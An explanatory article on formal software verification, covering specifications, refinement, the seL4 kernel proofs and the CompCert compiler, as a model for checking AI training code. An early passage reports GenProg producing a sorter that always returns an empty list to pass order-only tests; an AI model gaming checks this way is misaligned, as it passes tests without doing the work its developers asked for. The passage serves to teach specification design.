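# Formally Verified Software as a Model for AI Alignment Engineering

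## What does it mean to prove that software is correct?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish properties of computer programs. Engineers state in logic what a program must do, then build a proof that it does so on every permitted input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Alan Turing published a pen-and-paper proof of this kind in 1949, and software for checking such proofs followed in the 1970s, according to the survey *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020). For a long time, engineers could verify only small programs. Today a few systems in practical use have machine-checked proofs. The best known are the seL4 operating-system kernel, the CompCert compiler for the C language and the HACL* library of cryptographic code. Formal verification might also apply to the code that trains AI systems, where a programming mistake can cause a method that is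 sound in theory to fail.

### Specifications

A *specification* is a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of what a program must do. Sorting is the usual classroom example, because everyone knows what a sorted list is and the obvious specification, which requires only that the output be in ascending order, is wrong. Lecture notes from Northeastern University give a function that meets this requirement by keeping only the first element of the list, since a list of one element is always in order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran into the same gap by accident. They gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs code by imitating evolution, and their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

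A program has *functional correctness* when its behaviour matches its specification on every permitted input. For example, the *Sort* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* gives a full specification for sorting. A function f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is in order and is a permutation of l, meaning that it contains the same elements, each the same number of times.

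Software is therefore only ever correct relative to a specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a function called "inc" that subtracts one from its input. If the specification requires only that an integer goes in and an integer comes out, the function is provably correct. No proof can show that a specification captures what was wanted, because the requirement begins as an idea in somebody's head. The textbook quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Engineers can, however, write the specification in two different ways and prove the two equivalent. For sorting, one version compares each element with its neighbour and the other compares every pair of positions. A specification short enough to read also helps. In *Formally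 Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues needed 8 lines to specify a sorting program of about 900 lines.

### Proof and testing

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs. Consider this fragment of C, where x, y and z are integers:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

In *Correct OS kernel?*, Klein describes a code fragment for which two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, execute every line and take both branches. These tests satisfy the usual measures of test coverage, yet the fragment divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and again when x = 0 and y = −1. Klein still defends testing in general, since aircraft software depends on it and aircraft are very safe. But he objects that there is no easy way to know when the tests are complete. Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. Two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, and a machine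 that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years.

A proof avoids this problem by reasoning about the structure of the program. Insertion sort, the textbook's example, takes elements one at a time and puts each into its place in a list that is already in order. The proof must show that putting an element into an ordered list yields an ordered list, and that the new list holds exactly the old elements plus the new one. The empty list is in order, so the program sorts lists of one element correctly, and therefore lists of two, and so on for any length. This proof by induction takes about a page and covers infinitely many inputs.

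### From a correct algorithm to incorrect code

A proof that an algorithm is correct may not prove that the program running it is correct. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot hold the value, and repeating. If lo and hi mark the ends of the part still being searched, the middle is at (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. This formula is correct for mathematical integers because the result always lies between lo and hi.

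Computers usually store an integer in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and in Java a sum that passes the top wraps round to the bottom, which amounts to subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Take lo = 2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,100,000,000, both of which fit:

- The true sum is 4,100,000,000, which does not fit.
- After wrapping, the sum is 4,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −194,967,296.
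- Half of that is −97,483,648.

The right answer is 2,050,000,000. No array has an element at position −97,483,648, so a Java program stops with an error, and a C program behaves unpredictably.

Jon Bentley's well-regarded *Programming Pearls* (1986) computed the midpoint in a binary search as (lo + hi)/2 and included a proof that the search was correct. Joshua Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. As Bloch (2006) explains in *Extra, Extra*, the sum lo + hi overflows only for arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote. One repair is lo + (hi − lo)/2, which avoids computing the large sum. Bloch's first repair for C relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008.

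According to Computer Things, Bentley's mistake can be described either as proving the wrong property or as falsely assuming that integers cannot overflow. Modern verification tools can make that assumption explicit. Beckert and colleagues proved that no integer operation in their sorter overflows if the array has at most 2³¹ − 256 elements. This condition is part of the specification, where a user can see it.

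### Refinement and the verification boundary

The relation that Bentley's proof needed, between the mathematical algorithm and the code, is *refinement*. A detailed program refines a more abstract one if everything the detailed program can do is something the abstract one allows. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, writes this for a source program S and its compiled code C as

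∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

which reads: for every observable behaviour B, if C can show B, then S can show B. The arrow runs in one direction only, and this leaves the programmer some freedom. Suppose a specification asks for employee records in order of age but is silent on ties. The program may then put either of two forty-year-olds first, but it may not lose one of them. The overflowing midpoint fails the definition, because the code can produce −97,483,648 and the mathematical algorithm never can. Someone trying to prove refinement would get stuck at that line.

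Refinement is also transitive, so if the code refines a detailed design and the design refines an abstract specification, the code refines the specification. The seL4 team used this to split its proof into layers.

Every proof about software depends on a *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Ringer and colleagues trace the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. They report that later work divided the trusted base into formal models of components (such as the processor), components without a formal model (such as the operating system), and the tools that check the proof. For the Java sorter, the trusted base consists of the logical model of Java, the software and hardware that run Java programs, and the verification tool. The proof also depends on the assumption that the computer never runs out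 of memory.

The *verification boundary* is the line between code covered by a checked proof and code that is trusted without one. A single product often contains both. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes that users of HACL* must still trust the framework that checked the proofs, the compilers that turn the verified source into C and then into machine code, and any unverified code that the library calls. Saying only that a library "is verified" leaves out where this boundary lies.

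### The tools that check proofs

A *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. People supply the ideas, and automated procedures fill in routine steps. In the systems that Ringer and colleagues survey, this work produces a proof, which a small piece of software called the kernel can check. The automated procedures don't have to be small or free of errors, because the kernel rejects a bad proof whatever its origin. One group kept a checker for proofs about machine code to fewer than 2,700 lines, short enough for a person to read. A proof tool can still have a *soundness bug*, an error that lets it accept a false statement.

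An *SMT solver*, such as Z3, searches automatically for proofs of logical formulas, including formulas about arithmetic and arrays, so nobody has to write the proofs. It looks for values that would make a claim false, and if it establishes that there are none, the claim holds. Given the claim that (lo + hi)/2 lies between lo and hi for all non-negative 32-bit integers with lo ≤ hi, a solver can return a counterexample like the one above. But a solver may run for hours without an answer. It is also a large, complex program, and it becomes part of the trusted computing base unless it produces a proof that a small checker can verify.

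Many projects mix automation with human guidance. Beckert and colleagues used KeY, a verification tool for Java, with Z3 for some of the formulas. They performed only about 4,000 of the proof's roughly one million steps by hand, but they also wrote about 2,500 lines of annotations to guide the tool, and the project took four person-months.

### Proving the sorter or checking its output

Those four months of work produced a proof that, for every array within the length limit, the sorter terminates without an error and leaves the same elements in ascending order. The attempt also exposed a fault in the original version, which could run forever on an array that contained many copies of one value. In an earlier project, de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove that TimSort, the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python, was correct, and failed because TimSort was broken. Their work led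 to *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015), which identifies the conditions under which the Java version crashes and presents a repaired one.

There is another way to get a trustworthy sorted list: leave the sorter unproved and check what it returns, every time. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, points out that a single pass over the output settles whether it is in order, however hard that would be to prove of a complicated sorter. The checker must also confirm that the output is a permutation of the input. It can count how often each value occurs in both lists, or it can use a trick from UC Davis' *Lecture 11*. Turn the input a₁, …, a_N and the output b₁, …, b_N into polynomials:

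P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) and Q(x) = (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N)

If the lists hold the same elements, P and Q are the same polynomial. If they don't, P and Q agree at fewer than N values of x, so evaluating both at a random x will very probably show that they differ. With a thousand numbers and x drawn from a billion candidates, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

*Translation validation* means checking each output of an untrusted program instead of proving the program correct for all inputs. The term comes from compilers, where the checker compares each compiled program with its source. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler combined with a proved checker gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, because the combination releases only code that has passed the check. (The random polynomial test falls slightly short of this standard because it doesn't give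 certainty.) This approach is worthwhile when the checker is much smaller and simpler than the program whose output it checks.

Checking each output still has drawbacks. The checker adds time to every run, can't start until the sorter finishes, and leaves the user without a sorted list when it rejects an output. Leroy's definition of a verified compiler also allows such failures. A compiler that refuses every program satisfies it, since it never produces wrong code. A more basic limit is that checking only works for tasks like sorting, where somebody can state a property that the individual output must have and a program can test for it with a reasonable amount of computation.

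### The question for AI alignment

Developers of a modern AI system write a *training pipeline* rather than specifying the system's behaviour line by line. The pipeline is all the code that uses data, an objective and computing hardware to produce a trained network. The objective is a numerical score, and the pipeline adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, in many small steps that improve the score. The result is a *learned network*, which consists of the parameters and the function they compute. An *alignment technique* is a training or checking method meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. In one common technique, people compare pairs of the system's answers, and training then steers the network towards the kind of answer they preferred.

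On paper, an alignment technique consists of equations and a procedure, much as binary search does. Engineers then have to implement it in finite-precision arithmetic, across many processors, using large libraries that other people wrote. If the method subtracts a penalty for harmful answers but the code adds it, training will push the network toward harmful answers, even if the paper's argument is sound. A refinement proof would rule out this kind of error, so it is worth asking whether engineers could prove the technique's code correct, as others have done for a kernel, a compiler and a cryptographic library.

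It is less clear what a proof would guarantee for a training pipeline than for a sorting program. A sorter's specification describes the list it returns, so a proof that the sorter meets the specification covers every list it returns. A specification for a training pipeline could require every parameter update to follow the published equations, and the pipeline could meet it exactly while producing a network that behaves badly, unless somebody had also shown that the equations lead to good behaviour. Checking the trained network directly would require a specification of good behaviour. The newsletter Computer Things describes how, even for much simpler programs, properties that involve human concepts are often too hard to express in mathematics. Its example is whether people will see a few lines of text on a screen as aligned.

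## How does the seL4 proof run from specification to binary?

The kernel of an operating system runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a single mistake can damage anything else on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, much of it privileged. A *microkernel* contains only the functions that cannot work outside privileged mode. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs, and the microkernel stops them from interfering with one another. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the seL4 microkernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It provides threads (running sequences of instructions), separate address spaces, message passing, interrupt delivery and control over which programs may use which resources.

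Small size matters because verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, according to Heiser. Even a small kernel is hard to verify, because its parts depend so heavily on one another that nobody can prove them correct one at a time. The developers therefore designed seL4 with the proof in mind, as *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) explains. Most kernel operations first check every argument and permission without changing anything, then carry out a step that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. Interrupts stay off most of the time the kernel is running, so the proof doesn't have to cover an interruption after every instruction. User programs decide how to divide up memory, and the kernel only has to make sure that the pieces don't overlap.

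### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof assistant Isabelle contains three descriptions of seL4, each more detailed than the one before it. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how they differ. A thread can call the scheduler directly to give up the processor, using *yield*, one of seL4's six system calls (requests from a program to the kernel).

The *abstract specification* describes what each operation does but not how. For example, its scheduler may pick any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. The data structures are mostly sets, lists and trees. But the specification fixes the exact format of system-call arguments and error reports, because user programs depend on them.

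The *executable specification* describes how the kernel does these things. Its scheduler searches one queue for each priority, starting from the highest, and takes the first runnable thread, or the idle thread if it finds none. The team wrote this version in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. Kernel developers could then try real programs on the Haskell prototype, using simulated hardware, while the proof engineers reasoned about the translation. A mistake in the translation would not undermine the proof, because the proof connects the translated definitions, not the Haskell, to the C code.

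The third description is the C code. The developers rewrote the Haskell prototype by hand because Haskell's runtime system is much larger than seL4 and its automatic memory management is unsuitable for real-time use. The team then had to define what C code means. In their model, memory is a function from addresses to bytes, and types such as integers and structures are built on top. To make C easier to define this way, the programmers gave up some of its features, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

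### Forward simulation

The goal is to prove that the C code refines the abstract specification, whatever state the kernel starts in and whatever sequence of events follows. There are infinitely many sequences, so the team used *forward simulation*, which reduces the problem to single steps. They defined a relation R that links each concrete state to the abstract states it represents, and proved the following for every kind of step:

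If R(σ, s) holds and the concrete kernel can go from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

By induction, two kernels that start in related states stay related after any number of steps.

Suppose threads T1 and T2 have priority 9, T3 has priority 5, all three are runnable, and T1 yields. The abstract kernel may continue with T1, T2, T3 or the idle thread. The executable specification runs threads of equal priority in turn, so it continues with T2. The proof matches this step to the abstract outcome in which T2 runs, and the abstract and executable states are related again. If a bug in the scheduler's search could select a blocked thread, no abstract outcome would match, and the proof would fail. A second simulation shows that the C code, with its arrays and pointers, does what the executable specification does. Since refinement is transitive,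 the C code refines the abstract specification.

The abstract scheduler is permissive. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it, much as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies Leroy's definition of correctness. The executable specification excludes such a kernel because it fixes the order of priorities.

Between system calls, the model lets a user program make any change to the memory it can access, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too.

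### Invariants

The simulation of *yield* works only if the scheduler's queues contain only threads. Kernel memory gets reused, and if a queue still pointed to a deleted thread, the C code would read whatever now occupied that memory as if it were a thread. To rule this out, the team had to prove an *invariant*, a property that holds before and after every kernel operation. The proof has to cover the rest of the kernel as well as the scheduler, because any code that writes to memory might corrupt a queue.

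Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as the invariant that no kernel object sits at address 0. The hardest ones concern seL4's own algorithms, and deletion is a good example. A program holds rights over kernel objects through *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that combine a reference to an object with permission to use it in certain ways. The kernel records which capability came from which in a tree. Before it reuses a region of memory, it checks only that the capability for that region has no descendants in the tree. Three facts make this quick check sufficient:

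- Any object that still refers to other objects has a capability somewhere.
- Any capability for an object inside the region must be a descendant of the region's capability.
- If one object refers to another, the second can lead the kernel back to the first.

So if there are no descendants, nothing in the region is in use and no reference to it remains elsewhere. Klein and colleagues report that invariants took most of the effort of linking the two specifications, and that the refinement statements took at most 20%.

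The finished theorem also implies that, as long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer, and no system call can exploit a buffer overflow in it.

### Proving an optimisation

Programs on a microkernel exchange messages constantly, so seL4 has a hand-tuned "fastpath" for the most common cases. One of these is *ReplyWait*, which a server uses to answer one client and wait for the next. On the team's test board, it took 234 processor cycles on the fastpath and 1,453 on the ordinary path.

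The ordinary code completes the reply and then looks up the capability it needs for waiting. The fastpath does all its checks first, so it does the lookup before the reply. Because the reply could in principle change the result of the lookup, the team identified the part of the kernel's state that the lookup depends on and proved that the reply leaves it unchanged. They then showed that the fastpath refines the ordinary path in the executable specification, so they didn't need a new abstract specification for it.

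### From C code to machine code

The original proof, which the team finished in July 2009, ended at the C code. Users still had to trust the GCC compiler and assume that C meant the same thing in GCC as in the proof. The developers first tried replacing GCC with CompCert. The resulting kernel crashed because the scripts that controlled how the linker assembled the program relied on peculiarities of GCC, but this was easy to fix. The harder problem was that the developers had deliberately broken the C standard in places, for instance by turning integers into pointers to handle page tables. Klein and colleagues understood CompCert's theorem not to cover such code.

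Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, left GCC unproved and checked its output instead. They started from the kernel's binary file and a formal model of the ARM processor, which researchers at Cambridge had tested extensively against real chips. The check then goes through the kernel one function at a time:

1. A tool derives a logical description of what the function's machine code does, together with a proof that the description is right.
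2. Further tools translate this description and the C version of the function into a common, simple language.
3. Two SMT solvers, Z3 and Sonolar, try to prove that the machine code does only what the C version allows. For loops, the tool looks for points where the two versions can be lined up and uses induction on the visits to those points.

The solvers can also use the invariants from the earlier proof. This lets the method succeed on code that breaks the C standard, where the standard's guarantees don't help.

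Sewell and colleagues could check every function in the original proof when GCC 4.5.1 compiled the kernel at optimisation level 1. Level 2, seL4's normal setting, rearranges code more aggressively, and by 2014 the check succeeded for 214 of 266 functions at that level. Using level 1 typically made system calls 15–25% slower. The fastpath failed the check because the compiler had merged unmodelled hardware instructions into it.

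The binary proof removes the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base. It also removes the team's model of C, because the check fails if that model differs from the machine code's behaviour. The checking tool and the two solvers must now be trusted instead, so a soundness bug in one of them could still hide a mismatch.

### Integrity

Proving functional correctness doesn't show that the specification describes a secure kernel. To partly address this, the team proved security properties of the abstract specification. These properties also hold for the C code because it refines the specification. Klein and colleagues estimate that working at the abstract level reduced the effort by at least a factor of ten.

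*Integrity* means that a program cannot change anything without authorisation. A real system may contain thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so the proof uses a simpler *policy*, a graph whose nodes are groups of objects and whose arrows are rights, such as permission to write to another group's memory. The theorem is that if the system's capabilities grant no more authority than the policy allows, a kernel call changes only what the policy permits the caller to change.

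The integrity theorem covers one call. A companion theorem, *authority confinement*, shows that the capabilities still fit the policy after the call, so integrity holds for the next call too. Confinement excludes policies that let an untrusted program pass capabilities to another group, because that group's authority could then grow. Anyone who deploys seL4 has to choose a policy that meets the theorems' conditions and set the system up to match it.

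### Noninterference

It is harder to state that a program cannot read something than that it cannot write to it. A write changes the system's state, but comparing the states before and after a step in one run doesn't reveal what a program has learned. Noninterference compares two runs that differ only in secret data. If an observer sees the same thing in both runs whatever the secret is, the observer has learned nothing about it.

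For seL4, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, divide the system into partitions, and a policy defines which partitions may send information to which. Write s ~P t when states s and t look the same to partition P, and let Q be the partition that is running in both. The requirement for a single step is:

If s ~P t, and s ~Q t where the policy lets Q send information to P, then the states s′ and t′ after the step satisfy s′ ~P t′.

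Everything else in s and t may differ. For example, one partition might hold the encryption key 1234 in the first run and 9876 in the second, under a policy that forbids it to send anything to P. If the kernel gave P a page of memory that still contained the key, P would see different numbers in the two runs, and the proof would fail. The full theorem extends the requirement from one step to any number of steps.

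Refinement doesn't automatically preserve this kind of property. Klein and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets a public variable v1 to either 0 or 1. The specification never mentions the secret variable v2, so it looks harmless. But this program refines it:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

The specification allows each result, and together the results reveal whether v2 is zero. The team therefore had to remove every free choice in the abstract specification if a partition could see its outcome.

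The seL4 team also had to change the kernel's scheduler. The original leaked information through its scheduling decisions, according to *Verified information flow security*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The new scheduler gives each partition a fixed turn and uses priorities only among threads within a partition. The group completed the proof for this version in March 2013.

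Murray and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the code and configuration of the entire system. Every user program may be malicious, and all of them may work together. The theorem applies only if no partition receives device interrupts, which means drivers have to keep checking their devices, and no partition has the power to destroy something it shares with another.

### What the proofs assume

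The project publishes its assumptions in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- **Hardware:** The processor and memory behave as the formal model describes. Overheating or deliberate tampering can break this assumption.
- **Hand-written assembly:** About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, are correct.
- **Cache handling:** The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations, which the model leaves out.
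- **Boot code:** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- **Direct memory access:** Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or don't misbehave.
- **Timing channels:** Nobody learns secrets by measuring how long things take. Only the confidentiality result depends on this assumption.

Most of these assumptions could in principle become part of the proof, and other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management. Until then, people must review and test this code. The hardware assumption can also fail in mundane ways. One development board that Klein and colleagues used often produced interrupts that the kernel had switched off, which was impossible in their model.

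The developers know that the timing assumption is false. Murray and colleagues describe one timing channel, in which a partition makes a system call just before its turn ends. The kernel finishes the call before switching, so the next partition starts late. By choosing whether to cause the delay, the first partition can send a message that the policy forbids. Caches provide other channels, since a program runs faster or slower depending on what the previous one left in them. According to Sison (2026), earlier tests by Ge found that x86 and Arm processors had no instruction to clear many of their internal stores, so software could not close some of the channels. Sison and colleagues are now adding requirements for time protection to seL4's proofs.

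### Which versions have which proofs

Each proof applies to a particular kernel configuration on a particular kind of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page with later announcements on its *seL4 News* page. A dash means neither page lists a finished proof.

| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
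|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX8MM board | Yes | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fastpath | Yes | Yes | See below |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fastpath | – | – | – |

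In 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and proved functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. In that version, safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones under strict time limits. The company is now moving its functional correctness proof to 64-bit Arm.

The sources conflict on whether the RISC-V binary has been verified. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a proof of correct compilation for it, which Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, dates to May 2021. But the configurations page lists binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite board. It is unclear whether the RISC-V proof covers the current kernel. On 64-bit Arm and x86, users still have to trust the compiler.

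No finished proof covers seL4 running on several processor cores at once. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules a proof of a multikernel design for the third quarter of 2028. A product can therefore run seL4 without the guarantees seL4 is known for, so a buyer needs to ask about the exact processor, features and compiler settings.

### The HACMS helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how its mission computer used seL4 to separate critical functions, such as flight planning, from untrusted software running in Linux virtual machines. The helicopter made successful test flights with this system.

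Professional attackers had already broken into the original versions of the programme's vehicles. For the seL4 version, they were given full control of the Linux virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the system. Klein and colleagues, who are seL4's own developers, acknowledge that this doesn't prove security. The result is still useful evidence that the isolation works in a complete vehicle, where the proof's assumptions about hardware and configuration could have failed. The test mainly concerned integrity, since the attackers tried to affect the vehicle's behaviour, and it offers little evidence about timing channels. DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON security conference to "steal this drone", and according to Heiser nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

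## How can CompCert vouch for every program it compiles?

The seL4 team checked GCC's output for one program, their own kernel, and each new version of the kernel needs a new check. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria developed CompCert, a C compiler, and proved the compiler itself correct, so the proof applies to every program it compiles.

### Miscompilation

*Miscompilation* happens when a compiler silently turns a correct source program into machine code that does something else. The CompCert manual cites evidence that this is common. In 1995, the makers of a commercial test suite found faults in integer division in 12 of 20 commercial compilers. A decade later, Eide and Regehr tested 13 compilers on variables that hardware devices can read or change, and every one generated wrong code in some situation. Random testing has since found hundreds more bugs.

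Compiler bugs matter less for ordinary software because, as Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, tests run the compiled program and so can expose the compiler's mistakes along with the programmer's. A proof about source code can't. Suppose somebody proves that a C program never reads past the end of an array, and the compiler then wrongly deletes the comparison that stops a loop. The proof is still valid for the source code, but the compiled program may read past the end of the array. Makers of safety-critical software have traditionally responded by switching off all optimisations and reviewing the generated assembly code by hand. This is expensive, makes the program slower and doesn't fully solve the problem.

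### The semantic preservation theorem

Write Comp(S) = OK(C) when the compiler accepts the source program S and produces the code C. CompCert's main theorem is:

If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then ∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

The last part is the refinement relation from the first section, which means that the source program allows every observable behaviour of the compiled code. "Safe" means that S has no undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array, for which the C standard sets no requirements.

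An observable behaviour records whether the program terminates, runs forever or goes wrong, and the sequence of its inputs and outputs, including accesses to hardware devices. It leaves out the intermediate contents of memory and registers, which gives the compiler room to optimise.

The compiler needs the freedom that refinement allows because C leaves some choices to it. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023), a set of lectures on CompCert, gives an example with a variable `x` that starts at 0. The function `f` adds 1 to `x`, `g` subtracts 1 from it, and each returns the new value. The expression `f() + g()` is 1 if `f` runs first and −1 if `g` does. C lets the compiler pick either order.

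The safety condition exists because compilers routinely change what programs with undefined behavior do. If a program computes `x = 1/0` and never uses x, the compiler may delete the line, and a program that goes wrong under the language's rules then finishes normally. In another of Blazy's examples, a program prints element 2 of an array that has only elements 0 and 1. The compiled code doesn't check the index, so it usually prints some arbitrary number. The theorem applies only after a proof or an analysis tool has ruled out such errors in the source.

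The theorem implies that if every behaviour of the source program S meets a given specification, so does every behaviour of the compiled code C. One proof about the compiler therefore extends every later proof about a source program's observable behaviour to the compiled code.

Running time and memory use are not observable in this sense, so the theorem doesn't rule out timing channels. Blazy compares two functions that return either x or y depending on a secret bit. One uses an `if`, and the other combines the numbers with bitwise operations so that it does the same work whatever the bit is. Both return the same results, so CompCert's theorem would allow a compiler to turn the second into the first. Blazy and her colleagues had to prove separately, for a modified CompCert, that compilation preserves this protection against timing leaks.

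The theorem also doesn't guarantee that compilation succeeds or that S is the program its author wanted. For example, CompCert's definition of C gives integer overflow a definite result, so the compiler would preserve the overflowing midpoint from the first section.

### From C to assembly in small steps

The developers proved the theorem one *pass* at a time. Each pass makes a limited change, and its output becomes the input to the next, often in a new intermediate language slightly closer to machine code. Each language needs a mathematical definition of what its programs do. The table traces a program through these languages.

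| Language | What has changed on arrival |
|---|---|
| CompCert C | The starting point, after parsing and type-checking |
| Clight | Expressions no longer have side effects, and the order of evaluation is fixed |
| C#minor | Operations no longer depend on types: adding integers and adding fractions are different instructions |
| Cminor | Variables whose address the program uses have a place in stack memory |
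| CminorSel | Operations match the processor's: multiplying by 4 can become a rotation of bits |
| RTL | Each function is a graph of simple instructions with an unlimited supply of variables |
| LTL | Processor registers and stack slots have replaced the variables |
| Linear | The graph has become a list of instructions with labels and jumps |
| Mach | Each function's stack memory has an exact layout |
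| Asm | The instructions belong to a particular processor |

Most of the optimisations work on RTL and leave the program in that language. CompCert has 15 passes according to its manual and 18 according to Blazy. If each pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain, because refinement is transitive. If any pass reports an error, compilation stops.

Leroy describes the compiler as unremarkable, with techniques from textbooks of the early 1990s. It has an unusual number of intermediate languages because he found it easier to define several similar languages than to prove things about subsets of a single large one. The developers wrote the verified passes in Rocq's built-in programming language, so they could reason about the compiler's code directly, whereas the seL4 team first had to define in Isabelle what their C code meant.

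### One pass through a simulation diagram

*Constant propagation* replaces calculations whose result the compiler can work out in advance. Take this program:

```
a = 4;
b = a * 2;
print(b);
```

The pass first analyses the program and records, for every line, which variables are certain to have a known value when execution reaches it. It finds that `a` is 4 at the second line, so it rewrites that line as `b = 8`.

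To prove that this is harmless, one defines a relation ≈ between states of the original program and states of the optimised one. Here, two states are related if both programs are at the same line, all variables have the same values in both, and the analysis's record for that line is true. The proof then has to complete a square like this one for every step:

```
original:    line 2, a = 4   -- b = a * 2 -->   line 3, a = 4, b = 8
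                   ≈                                   ≈
optimised:   line 2, a = 4   --   b = 8   -->   line 3, a = 4, b = 8
```

The top edge and the left-hand ≈ are given. The proof must show that the bottom edge exists, with the same inputs and outputs as the top, and that the right-hand ≈ holds. The record "a is 4" is true at line 2, so the original program computes 4 × 2 and gets 8, the value the optimised program already contains. The first line is the same in both programs, and both print 8 at the third. Joining the squares shows that the two programs behave identically from start to finish.

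A faulty version of the pass would leave a square that nobody can complete. Suppose a is 2,000,000,000 and the compiler calculates with integers of unlimited size. It would write `b = 4000000000`, but on a 32-bit processor that wraps round on overflow, the original line gives −294,967,296, so the states on the right of the square don't match. The proof would also fail if the analysis overlooked a jump back to line 2 from a place where a is 5.

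The real proof goes through the kinds of instruction that RTL has, eight in Leroy's account, and completes the square for each kind using arbitrary values rather than those of a particular program. Every program, however long, is built from those kinds of instruction, so a finite proof can cover them all.

CompCert's proofs mostly run in the opposite direction from seL4's. They start from a step of the source program, because that makes the induction easier. Alone, such a proof shows only that the compiled code can do what the source does, and it might also do other things. But the target language is deterministic, so a program given the same inputs has exactly one behaviour, which must be the source's. This argument fails where C leaves the order of evaluation open, so that stage needs a proof in the same direction as seL4's.

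Not every pass matches steps one to one. A single source step may become several machine instructions, or none if the pass deletes something. A faulty compiler could therefore turn an endless loop that does nothing into an empty program. Each turn of the loop would match zero steps of the compiled code and the states would stay related, even though the source runs forever and the compiled program stops. To exclude this, the proof assigns a natural number to each source state and requires that number to fall whenever a source step matches zero compiled steps. A natural number can't keep falling forever, so if the source keeps running, the compiled code must eventually take a step.

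### Proposing and checking a register allocation

RTL programs can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers. *Register allocation* decides which variables share a register and which are stored in slower memory. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at the same time.

This amounts to colouring a graph. Each variable is a point, each register is a colour, and a line joins any two variables that conflict and so need different colours. No known method finds the best colouring quickly for every graph, so compilers use elaborate rules of thumb, which are hard to prove correct. Checking a proposed colouring is easy, because it only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. CompCert's developers therefore wrote the colouring program in OCaml, a general-purpose language, without proving it correct. They then wrote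 a small checker in Rocq and proved that it accepts only valid colourings.

Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, extended the idea to the whole pass, including the instructions that move values to memory and back. Their checker compares the code before and after allocation. Consider a function that receives a and b in registers R1 and R2 and must return its result in R1. The left column is the original and the right column is the allocator's proposal:

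```
c = a + b        R2 = R1 + R2
d = c + a        R1 = R2 + R1
return d         return R1
```

The checker first confirms that the instructions correspond. It then works backwards and collects the equations that must hold for both versions to give the same result:

1. Before the return, d must equal R1.
2. The second line puts d into R1, which settles that equation. Its inputs must also agree, so before this line c must equal R2 and a must equal R1.
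3. The first line puts c into R2. Before it, a must equal R1 and b must equal R2.

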